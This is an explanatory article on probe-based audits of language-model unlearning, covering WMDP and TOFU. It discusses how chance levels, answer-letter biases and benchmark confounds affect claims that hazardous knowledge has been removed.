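# Chance levels, answer-format artifacts and dataset confounds in probe audits of unlearning

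## How a probe is used to audit unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds some chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The idea grew out of privacy law. When people gained the right to have their data deleted, companies also had to deal with models already trained on that data. With large language models, the target has widened from single records to whole subjects, such as the laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. One common way to check whether a subject has been removed is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that the model computes internally, and test whether the probe can pick the right answers to four-option exam questions. If it gets about 25% of them right, the score expected from blind guessing, researchers tend to conclude that the knowledge is gone, though this conclusion depends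 on several assumptions.

### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning method turns a *base model* into an *unlearned model* using two collections of data. The *forget set* holds data or questions that cover the knowledge to be removed, and the *retain set* holds data that covers the knowledge to be kept.

The usual standard of perfect success is a *retained reference*, a model that somebody trained without the forget set at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, write it as

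$$\theta_r = A(D_{tr} \setminus D_f),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D_{tr}$ the whole training set and $D_f$ the forget set. They count unlearning as successful when the unlearned model's scores roughly match the reference's scores on the forget set, on the retain set and on general text. For hazardous knowledge nobody has the reference. Building it would mean filtering the training corpus and training a large model again from nothing, and a developer who could afford that would have no need to unlearn. So an audit of such knowledge usually has to guess how the reference would have scored.

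### Two benchmarks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the question set behind most of these audits, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber), 1,273 on biosecurity (WMDP-Bio) and 408 on chemistry (WMDP-Chem). The first release had 4,157, so accuracies from the two versions are not based on quite the same questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set is called a proxy because the writers avoided the most dangerous material and asked about its precursors, components and neighbouring topics, on the theory that a model that didn't know these wouldn't know the dangerous material either.

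Each question has four options, labeled A to D. A harmless question in the same format would ask which organ pumps blood through the body and offer the liver, the heart, the lung and the kidney. The prompt opens with a line naming the subject, then gives the question and options, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the scores the model assigns to the four letters as the next token and takes the highest-scoring letter as the model's answer.

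TOFU avoids the problem of the missing reference by using questions and answers about the lives of invented authors, such as which city a novelist grew up in. A model that predates the dataset cannot have been trained on facts about them, so researchers first fine-tune it (train it a little further) on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them (40, 200 or 400 pairs). They also fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining pairs. That copy is a genuine retained reference for the invented authors, and training it takes little compute.

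The standard TOFU score compares the unlearned model directly with the reference model. For each question in the forget set, the evaluator divides the average probability a model gives several wrong answers by the probability it gives a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models, and a high p-value counts as good forgetting. TOFU's answers are free text, so someone must write wrong options before a four-way probe has answer letters to predict.

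### Why the answers alone cannot show removal

The cheapest audit puts the questions to the unlearned model and counts:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $y_i$ the correct letter, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's choice, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) gives this formula for WMDP and takes the result to reflect whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge", so the reading is still in use.

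Low accuracy shows that the model no longer outputs the right letters under that prompt, but not why. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may hold more knowledge than its outputs reveal, for example because it learned to refuse during training.

The method of Liu and colleagues comes close to showing that low accuracy can't establish that knowledge has been removed from a model, though that was not their purpose. They put a second, smaller model in front of the language model to classify each incoming prompt. If the prompt concerns material in the forget set, the system adds noise to the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the prompt's words, before the language model processes them. With this method, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, drops from 64.2% to 24.7% on WMDP-Bio. Judged by accuracy alone, this would be the most thorough removal in their comparison, yet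 the language model's weights are unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the weights can skip the classifier and use the base model. Their stated aim is to match the outputs of a retained reference model for users who see only outputs, and the method may work well for that purpose.

### Hidden states and linear probes

To find information that a model's answers don't reveal, an auditor needs to look at what the model computes before it answers. A typical language model splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Layers then rewrite these vectors in sequence, and at each position a layer can use the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector that a layer computes at a token position is a *hidden state*. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. After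 the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into *logits*, a score for every token that could come next. The logits determine the answer letter, but the hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect it.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some label while the model itself stays fixed. For multiple-choice questions the natural place to take the hidden state is the last token of the prompt, because that position can draw on the question and all four options. A *linear* probe does nothing more elaborate than weighted sums. With four possible labels it has one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each label $k$, and for a hidden state $h$ it computes

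$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}.$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any four sums into four probabilities that add up to one. If the sums for A, B, C and D are 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the probabilities are about 0.69, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, and the probe's prediction is A. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, typically by minimising the average of $-\log p(y_i \mid h_i)$ over the training questions. The researcher then uses the earlier formula to measure accuracy on questions that were not used in training.

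A *letter probe* is a linear classifier trained to predict the letter of the correct option. On Zephyr-7B it has 4 × 4,096 + 4 = 16,388 parameters, compared with about seven billion in the model. It is kept small because a large classifier might work out part of the answer by itself, whereas a linear one can succeed only if the hidden state already contains information that a weighted sum can pick out. Suppose that a model has learned to refuse questions about the heart, but its middle layers still encode which option is correct. Its question-answering score would fall, but a letter probe on those layers could still do well.

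### The audit in the WMDP paper

Li and colleagues tested their own unlearning method. In the first version of their paper, they called it CUT and described it as steering the model's hidden states on hazardous text in a novice-like direction. In further experiments, they found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the hidden states larger. They simplified the method and renamed it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and they now report results for RMU.

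RMU works on hidden states directly, which is worth knowing before one reads a probe's score on them. It picks a layer $\ell$ and a random direction $u$ that stays the same throughout training. For text $x$ from the forget set, with $L$ tokens, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$ in the model under training and $c$ is a scaling constant. In words, it drags every hidden state on hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, which the later layers then have trouble processing. A companion term, with a weight that the developer chooses, penalises any change in the hidden states on retain text, for which the authors used Wikipedia articles.

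Li and colleagues report that question-answering accuracy fell sharply after RMU on the two subjects they targeted. These are the percentages before and after. MMLU is a general exam of four-option questions across many school and university subjects.

| Model | Bio | Cyber | Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
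| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. Accuracy on the chemistry questions barely changed. The unlearning separated knowledge to remove from knowledge to keep less cleanly than the overall MMLU scores suggest. Zephyr-7B kept most of its score on MMLU's college biology questions (68.1% to 63.2%) but fell to chance level on its introductory virology questions (52.4% to 25.9%), which cover knowledge the model was meant to keep.

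"The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" trains a four-way linear probe on the hidden states of the RMU models, using half of WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber for training and the other half for testing. At the current question counts, that leaves about 637 test questions for biology and 994 for cybersecurity. The paper repeats the procedure at every layer, in case the knowledge is missing from the last layer but remains in the middle of the network.

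They plot the accuracies layer by layer and describe them as only "slightly better than random" for both subjects and across model sizes. They infer that RMU has altered the model in a way that prevents recall, rather than just hiding the information superficially. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a null result, and they are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They write that since RMU changes the weights of just three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget texts restored the lost performance.

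Because RMU updates only layers $\ell-2$ to $\ell$, the every-layer plot can show its effect only from layer $\ell-2$ upwards. In earlier layers, the base and unlearned models have identical hidden states for the same prompt, so a given probe must score the same on both. A low accuracy in those layers may be genuine, but unlearning did not cause it.

Zephyr-7B's 31.2% on WMDP-Bio is 6.2 points above the 25% expected from blind guessing, or roughly 79 more right answers out of 1,273. The probes also scored slightly above random. *The WMDP Benchmark* treats both differences as negligible.

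### How two later papers reused it

Liu and colleagues adopted the probe to evaluate embedding-corrupted prompts, but changed its input to the model's output logits. They trained this four-way linear probe on half of the questions from all three WMDP subjects and tested it on the other half. They specified in advance that successful unlearning should reduce the probe's accuracy to 0.25.

Logits are a poorer place to probe than hidden states. In a standard model, logits are a linear function of the last layer's hidden state after rescaling, so a linear probe on logits can find nothing that a linear probe on that rescaled hidden state could not. It also leaves the middle layers, where masked knowledge might sit, unexamined. Probing logits fits the paper's threat model, in which attackers see only text and logits, but it provides only a second check on the outputs. It cannot establish that the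 model has lost any knowledge, and this unlearning method certainly removes none from the weights.

They also use the 25% figure earlier, when choosing the strength of the noise. They tune the noise until the corrupted model's scores approach those of a retained reference. No such reference is available, so they substitute an estimate, which they note may simply be the score from random guessing for classification tasks. If a developer has tuned a method towards 25%, a result near 25% confirms that the tuning worked.

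Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, stayed closer to the original. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), trains the model to continue hazardous text as the base model would if a novice, not an expert, had written it. They ran the WMDP probe on Zephyr-7B at each layer to look for traces of latent knowledge, and compared ELM with RMU and RepNoise. Probe accuracy stayed near chance at every layer for the ELM and RMU models. It was higher for the RepNoise model, especially on cybersecurity, which they took as a sign of partial retention.

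The question-answering scores follow the same pattern as the probe scores. On cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B scored 37.7% after RepNoise, 27.2% after ELM and 27.3% after RMU. On biology, all three methods left it between 29.7% and 30.5%. The probe scores were therefore lowest where the question-answering scores were already low, which makes it hard to tell how much the probe added. Zephyr-7B is also a favourable case for RMU, which left biology accuracy at 49.4% on Llama3-8B in the same paper.

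Gandikota and colleagues also measured the size of the hidden states. On forget-set text, both ELM and RMU produced abnormal values in the early layers. The values returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the final layer with RMU. Probe accuracy can evidently be close to 25% for two models whose hidden states behave quite differently. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that a model could keep harmful knowledge that their metrics fail to detect, which could create a false sense of security.

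### Four premises

Written out, the step from "the probe scores about 25%" to "the knowledge is gone" needs the following.

1. A probe on a model without the knowledge would score 25%.
2. Any accuracy above that floor comes from knowledge of the subject and not from cues in the questions.
3. If knowledge remained in the model, it would raise the probe's score.
4. The test set is large enough to tell a score at the floor from a score above it.

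All four are claims about particular models, questions and procedures, so evidence can support or undermine them, and the rest of the text tests them. They have different roles in the argument and would fail in different ways.

Without a retained model to compare against, auditors use 25% accuracy as the floor. Liu and colleagues are unusually explicit in assuming that a linear probe on a retained model would score at the level of random guessing, and they add only that reaching the same accuracy "might imply indistinguishability". Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but a probe trained on several hundred exam questions is not guessing blindly, so its floor could be different. If so, 25% is the wrong figure to call "chance", and a probe that scores 25% could be above or below its floor.

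The assumption about cues matters even when a probe scores at chance, because auditors interpret that score by comparing it with scores on other models. They trust the probe because it does well on models that have the knowledge, and Gandikota and colleagues interpret the higher probe scores on RepNoise as retained knowledge. If some of that accuracy came from cues such as the length or wording of the options, RepNoise may have retained less knowledge than it appears to. A fall to 25% after RMU could also partly reflect the loss of those cues, since a method that overwrites hidden states on hazardous text could erase information about option length along with the knowledge.

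The audit depends mostly on the claim that surviving knowledge would show up in the probe's score. A linear probe detects only what a weighted sum of one hidden state can separate, given the available training questions. Knowledge in another form would not change the accuracy, and later experiments have recovered knowledge from models that had appeared free of it. Missing surviving knowledge is also more dangerous than mistaking a cue for knowledge, because the developer then releases a model under a false description rather than doing some unnecessary work.

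How to interpret a score "slightly better than random" depends on the sample size. With 637 test questions, one percentage point is about six questions. A hypothetical probe with 28% accuracy would get about 178 right, compared with about 159 at the 25% chance level. Those 19 extra correct answers could be luck, or they could reflect biology knowledge that remained after unlearning.

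## What accuracy counts as chance

The 25% floor assumes blind guessing, but a trained probe can pick up regularities in the questions that have nothing to do with biology or computer security. A probe's *chance level* is the average accuracy that the same kind of classifier would reach, with the same questions, layer, and training and test halves, if the hidden states held no knowledge of the answers.

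An auditor can't measure chance accuracy directly, because that would require hidden states the auditor doesn't have. Researchers instead use one of four numbers: the score of uniform guessing, the share of the most common label, the average score of a probe trained on shuffled labels, or the score of a model trained without the forget set. These numbers can differ by several percentage points, and verdicts on unlearning often depend on smaller differences.

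### Four numbers with one name

Uniform guessing among $k$ options gives an expected accuracy of $1/k$, or 25% for four options. This holds even if some letters are correct more often than others. If A, B, C and D are correct in shares $p_A$ to $p_D$, the expected accuracy is $0.25\,(p_A+p_B+p_C+p_D) = 0.25$, because the shares sum to 1.

A probe can score above 25% on four-option questions by learning how often each letter is correct. Suppose that A is correct for 22% of the questions, B for 24%, C for 26% and D for 28%. A probe that always predicts D scores 28% without using any information from the model. A linear probe can easily learn to do this. If the hidden states carry no information about the answer, the best it can do in training is to set its weights to zero and let the four constants $b_k$ reproduce the letter shares, which makes it predict D for every question.

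To get a shuffled-label average, a researcher randomly reassigns the answer letters among the questions, trains and tests a probe, and averages its accuracy over many repeats. The shuffling breaks any link between hidden state and label but keeps each letter's share. With the key above, the average depends on how the probe behaves. It is 28% if the probe always predicts D, and $0.22^2+0.24^2+0.26^2+0.28^2$, or about 25.2%, if the probe fits the noise in its training half and predicts each letter in proportion to its share.

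*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of how language models learn words, reports such a gap. The probe had to identify which of ten shapes a hidden state represented, so uniform guessing would give 10%. Over 100 random shuffles, accuracy on the 80 items averaged 11.5%. The difference hardly matters there because the real probe reached 99.2%. On half of WMDP-Bio, however, a gap of 1.5 points would be about ten questions, and disputes over an unlearned model are usually about a few dozen.

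A *retrained reference*, which Liu and colleagues call a retained model, can score above chance because it may have learned some of the answers from other data, and its probe can also use the cues in the questions. A score above the shuffled-label average shows that the hidden states carry information that predicts the answers. Only a score above the reference's suggests that this information came from the forget set.

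### When one label is much commoner

Letter shares are usually close to a quarter each. The imbalance is much larger for a *correctness probe*, which takes a question with one proposed answer and classifies that answer as right or wrong. If the researcher includes all four options of every question, three quarters of the examples are wrong answers, so a probe that always predicts "wrong" scores 75%. A reader who assumed that chance was 50%, as one might for a yes-or-no judgment, would mistake that score for evidence of considerable knowledge.

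One remedy is to balance the examples. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer for every question, taking the incorrect one from the model's own wrong responses where possible. Always predicting "wrong" then scores 50%. The paper reports the average probability of correctness that the probe assigns to the correct answers. An uninformative probe trained on balanced pairs should assign about 0.5, so the average should be compared with 0.5, not 0. The average would also rise if the probe gave every answer a higher probability, so the probabilities for incorrect answers need checking too.

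A researcher who wants to keep all four options can change the measure instead. *Balanced accuracy* is the average, over the labels, of the share of examples with that label that the probe gets right:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\text{correct predictions among examples with label } j}{\text{number of examples with label } j}.$$

The probe that always predicts "wrong" labels 100% of the wrong answers and 0% of the right ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is the average, 50%. The letter probe that always predicts D falls back to 25% in the same way. Suppose 100 questions have 100 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a probe correctly labels 40 of the right answers and 270 of the wrong ones. Its plain accuracy is 310 out of 400, or 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the 75% from always predicting "wrong". Its balanced accuracy is $(0.40+0.90)/2 = 65\%$, which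 is 15 points above the chance level of 50%.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off between "right" and "wrong". It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Without any signal it is 0.5 on average, however unequal the labels are. If a probe gives the right answer 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 on every question, all four scores are below one half, so it labels every answer "wrong" and its accuracy is exactly the 75% floor. Its AUROC is still 0.67, because the right answer scores higher than two of the three wrong ones.

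Both measures remove only the advantage of guessing the most common label. Other things, such as right answers that tend to be longer, can still raise a score without knowledge.

### The distance above the floor

Once the floor is settled, a raw accuracy is easier to interpret as a share of the range that was open to the probe:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}.$$

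Normalized accuracy, $(\text{accuracy}-\text{chance})/(1-\text{chance})$, is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe. If chance is 25%, an accuracy of 29% normalizes to $(0.29-0.25)/0.75$, or 5.3%. If chance is 28%, as with the uneven answer key above, the same accuracy normalizes to $(0.29-0.28)/0.72$, or 1.4%, which reduces the apparent knowledge by almost three quarters.

The same formula works for a model's own answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that RMU lowered a model's accuracy from 64.5% to 28.0% on WMDP-Bio and from 44.3% to 28.6% on WMDP-Cyber. With a floor of 25%, the model's score fell from 52.7% to 4.0% of the range above chance in biology, and from 25.7% to 4.8% in cybersecurity. Although the final scores are similar, RMU removed about 92% of the above-chance score in biology and about 81% in cybersecurity, where the model started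 closer to chance.

### Whether an unlearned model should score 25%

All of this assumes that a model without the hazardous knowledge would have to guess at random. Whether that is true depends on where the knowledge came from. WMDP includes texts on biosecurity and cybersecurity that developers use as the forget set. If a model had learned what the questions test from texts like these alone, it would score near 25% when trained without them.

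Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SHRED*. SHRED is an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the words in a forget text that are least predictable to the model, on the theory that names, dates and technical terms hold the specific information. It can therefore remove only what the texts contain. It lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber by only about 3 to 5 points, so its developers had a motive to look for the fault in the benchmark, but their check is simple and anyone could repeat it.

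For every question, they took the words of at least seven characters from the correct answer, dropped common function words, and searched the forget corpus for the rest. At least one such word turned up for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers. Of the first five cybersecurity matches, which they read, four were coincidences. One question asks where to put a guard value that protects a program's return address, and the matching text mentions the hardware addresses of network cards. Another asks what a malicious macro does, and its match is the word "downloads" inside a link to router firmware. The one real match shows the command that the question asks about, with a different setting.

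One in five of 46.1% is about 9%. Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus could have taught the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, and conclude that a substantial part of WMDP depends on knowledge from outside the corpus. Their estimate is imprecise because they checked only five cases, which would fit a true rate of genuine matches anywhere from about 1% to 70%. They call 46.1% an upper bound, but the true share could be higher because the search misses answers made up of short words or numbers. They read none of the biology matches, and long biological terms would turn up by accident in almost any biology text. Still, more than half of the cybersecurity answers share no long word with the corpus, so the corpus is unlikely to have been the main source for those.

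If 15% of the WMDP-Cyber questions depend on the forget corpus, a model that scores 44.3% when trained with the corpus would, if trained without it, score 25% on those questions and about 44.3% on the others. Its overall accuracy would be $0.15\times 25 + 0.85\times 44.3$, or about 41%, which is far above RMU's 28.6%. Hu and colleagues think RMU scores this low because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole domain, including on questions that don't depend on the corpus.

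Unlearning on WMDP aims to remove a dangerous subject, not those particular documents, which are only a sample of it. *EvoMU* (2026), another paper on unlearning methods, also treats the benchmark as a test of suppressed capability rather than of removed memories. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. This may well be right as a claim about safety, but it would be just as true of a model that had also lost its general grasp of computing, so a low score can't show that the unlearning was precise.

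Even with the whole subject as the target, 25% is probably too low. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which tests an unlearning method on Gemma 2 9B, human raters went through 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them test harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The base model scored 58% overall. If unlearning sends the 108 hazardous questions to 25% and leaves the 20 harmless ones at 58%, the total is

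$$\frac{0.25\times 108+0.58\times 20}{128}\approx 0.30.$$

The paper calls this conservative because the harmless questions are easier than average. If the model got all 20 of them right, the floor would be 37%.

The same calculation for the model that went from 44.3% to 28.6% gives a floor of 28.0%, or again about 37% if it knew every harmless answer. Its final score can therefore be close to chance or well below it, depending on which floor applies.

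| Assumed floor | Reason for it | Rescaled score at 28.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | uniform guessing | 4.8% |
| 28.0% | harmless questions stay at 44.3% | 0.8% |
| 36.7% | the model gets every harmless question right | −12.8% |
| 41.4% | only 15% of the questions depend on the corpus | −21.8% |

From top to bottom, the interpretations are that the model has kept a little hazardous knowledge, has kept almost none, or has lost knowledge it should have kept. These scores are for written answers, and a letter probe on the same hidden states could do better or worse on the harmless questions. But if those questions remain in the test set, a probe accuracy of exactly 25% could be a bad sign. The unlearning may have damaged harmless knowledge, or the probe may be unable to read knowledge that is still there.

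### The retrained reference as a floor

A retrained reference model would settle most of the question of what counts as chance, because the auditor could run the same measurement on it and use its score as the chance level. Where references exist, their scores can be far from uniform guessing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* also tested Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, which the model had never trained on. The model got more than 63% right because the wording gave many answers away. The sample question in the paper has six options, so uniform guessing would get about 17%.

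The benchmarks in the SHRED paper show how much the floor can vary between tests. The Hubble benchmark uses 8-billion-parameter models that researchers trained from scratch with and without chosen texts. One measure is the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's continuation of a forget-set passage and the true continuation. For facts about people and places, the model trained on the passages scored 1.000 and the reference model, trained without them, scored 0.119. For literary texts, the scores were 0.197 and 0.169. An auditor who took zero as the floor would wrongly conclude that the reference model had retained a lot of the literature.

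Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used retrained models as the reference for a probe-based measure. Their linear probes predict whether a question belongs to the forget set, and they estimate how much of this information the base and unlearned models share. On TOFU, across three model families of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the shared information was 0.002 or 0.003 bits for the retrained models, so the true floor for that measure was close to zero. It was between 0.07 and 0.45 bits for five unlearning methods, and RMU, the best of them, had 0.07 to 0.09 bits. The result doesn't carry over to a letter probe, which predicts a different label.

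Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, go further and build the reference into the score. *Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one model with the corresponding hidden state from another model run on the same text. They patch into the base model, which has learned about all the authors in TOFU, and measure how much its log-probability for the right answer drops.

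They do this twice at each layer $l$. Hidden states from the reference cause a drop $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$, which shows how much the base model relied on knowledge that the reference lacks. Hidden states from the unlearned model cause a drop $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If the unlearned model has really lost the fact, its hidden states should do as much harm as the reference's. The ratio of the two drops, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the share erased at that layer. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) for one question averages these shares, and gives more weight to layers where the reference causes a bigger drop:

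$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l}\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{l}\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}.$$

The sums leave out layers where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$ is 0.05 or less, since a drop that small is probably noise. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the hidden states are no more useful to the base model than those of a model that never had the knowledge.

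In one example from Lee and colleagues, a model had learned to give replies like "I don't know" instead of naming an author's genre, historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference's hidden states lowered the base model's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, which gives an erasure score of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209. A simpler method, which converts each hidden state directly into words with the model's own output matrix, gave a score of 0.801 for the same question. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the vectors so that the fixed matrix could no longer decode them, though the base model's later layers still could.

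The scale was tested on models trained without 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The last score is 1 by construction because that model is the reference, but the middle two are evidence that the scale tracks missing knowledge. The score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that weren't, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a best threshold of 0.77. An auditor who required a score near 1 would therefore probably fail some models that had never seen the data. The reference is one of many possible training runs, and scores vary between runs.

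The study also ranked 150 unlearned models without the reference, using the average $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$ alone, and the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.994 with the full score). But without the reference the scale has no upper end, so the ranking shows which model has forgotten more, not whether any of them has forgotten enough. Probe accuracies without a reference have the same weakness. A difference between 27% and 31% may be a reason to prefer one method, but neither figure shows that a model has reached the floor. Even with the reference, the score stops at 1, so it can't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that has lost more.

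### Why large models lack a reference

Lee and colleagues validated their score only on TOFU, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a reference is often unavailable in production. The obvious reason is the expense of retraining from scratch, which Goel and colleagues call infeasible for large models.

Apart from the cost, someone would have to decide which documents to leave out, and the SHRED check suggests that the published forget corpus is a poor guide. Filtering out only those texts might give a reference model that still scores about 41% on WMDP-Cyber. Filtering out everything that helps with the questions would remove ordinary manuals and textbooks, and the resulting model would lack knowledge that the unlearning was supposed to preserve. Two careful developers could exclude different documents and get different floors for the same benchmark.

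## Answer letters and option positions

The label that a letter probe predicts is arbitrary. In the question about which organ pumps blood, the heart is option B only because the writer listed it second. If it were listed elsewhere, the correct letter would be A, C or D. A hidden state from which a probe can predict the letter therefore has to contain both which option is right and which letter that option has in this prompt. Researchers call the link between an option and its letter *symbol binding*. A model can learn in training that the heart pumps blood, but it has to work out the binding afresh for each prompt.

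A letter probe's score depends on what the model knows about the subject, how well it links each letter to its option, and any bias toward particular letters in the model or the answer key. The last two factors can make the score too high or too low as a measure of that knowledge.

### How a model gets from an option to a letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) traced both steps in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training linear probes on 90% of them and testing on the other 10%, about 237. Their prompts put each option on its own line and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be the letter.

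One of their probes gives a yes-or-no output at the line break after each option. Taking the highest-scoring option as the answer gives a four-way accuracy without predicting a letter. Accuracy was poor in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and stayed high to the end. Without retraining, the same probes also ranked the options perfectly on a simple task that required copying a colour from the question, starting at layer 12 of 28 in the Llama model and layer 20 of 36 in the Qwen model.

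They also trained four-way probes at every layer on the tokens after the last option. At the line break that ends the list, probes in the middle layers could identify the right option before the model had processed the word "Answer". On the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

In an ordinary prompt the second option is always B, so neither result shows whether the probe detects an option's letter or its position. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the labels might run C, A, D, B. They applied the trained probes to these prompts and scored each prediction against both the letter and the position.

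| Where the probe reads | Scored on the letter | Scored on the place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | collapses in all layers | stays high in the middle layers |
| "Answer: (" | nears 100% in the late layers | collapses in the late layers |

The models seem to pick a position in the list soon after reading the options, and to convert it into a letter only just before answering. Activation patching supports this. Wong and colleagues swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, then copied the yes-or-no probe's score from the right option to the wrong one. This reversed 87% of the drop in the logit of the right option's old letter in the Llama model, and 45% in the Qwen model. Patching the part of the hidden state that the four-way probe reads had almost no effect at the end of the list, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter.

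The study covers two models of modest size, one prompt template and easy questions, and the layers may differ in other settings. But if the pattern is general, an audit that probes only the last token of the prompt could get a score near 25% in the middle layers of a model that answers every question correctly, because the answer is still stored at an earlier token. Repeating the probe at every layer doesn't fix this, since it still leaves out the other positions. A low score in the middle layers is informative only if the base model scores higher there.

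### How letters can raise a score

A preference for one letter raises accuracy only if the answer key leans the same way. Suppose letter $k$ is correct in a share $p_k$ of the questions, and a model without any knowledge chooses it in a share $q_k$. Its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{k} p_k q_k = \frac{1}{4} + \sum_{k}\left(p_k-\frac{1}{4}\right)\left(q_k-\frac{1}{4}\right).$$

The last sum is zero if either the answer key or the model's choices are spread evenly across the letters. It is positive if the model favours the letters that are most often correct, and negative if it avoids them.

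A model's preference for certain answer letters can be large. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 right answers at each letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Although the model's knowledge stayed the same, its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

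A model without knowledge that chose letters in LLaMA-30B's proportions would score 24.4% on the illustrative key from the previous section (22% A, 24% B, 26% C, 28% D) and 25.6% on the reverse key. The effect is small because the key is only slightly uneven. A trained probe can exploit an uneven key more fully by always predicting the most common letter. Nobody seems to have published letter counts for WMDP, but anyone with the questions can count them, and an audit should report the counts for its training and test halves.

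A model might favour A because of the letter itself or because A comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated these effects by shuffling the letters in some prompts and removing them in others. For each letter, they computed the model's accuracy on questions where that letter was the right answer, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the bias was 5.5 percentage points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of it came from the letters rather than the positions. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions when the letters were removed.

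These models date from 2023, but so does Zephyr-7B, which many unlearning papers still use. Later work found similar problems. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that shuffling the options lowered every tested model's score, by varying amounts. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn and found that some models tended not to choose D, whereas earlier work had emphasised a bias towards A. An auditor therefore can't assume the direction of the bias and has to measure it on the model being audited.

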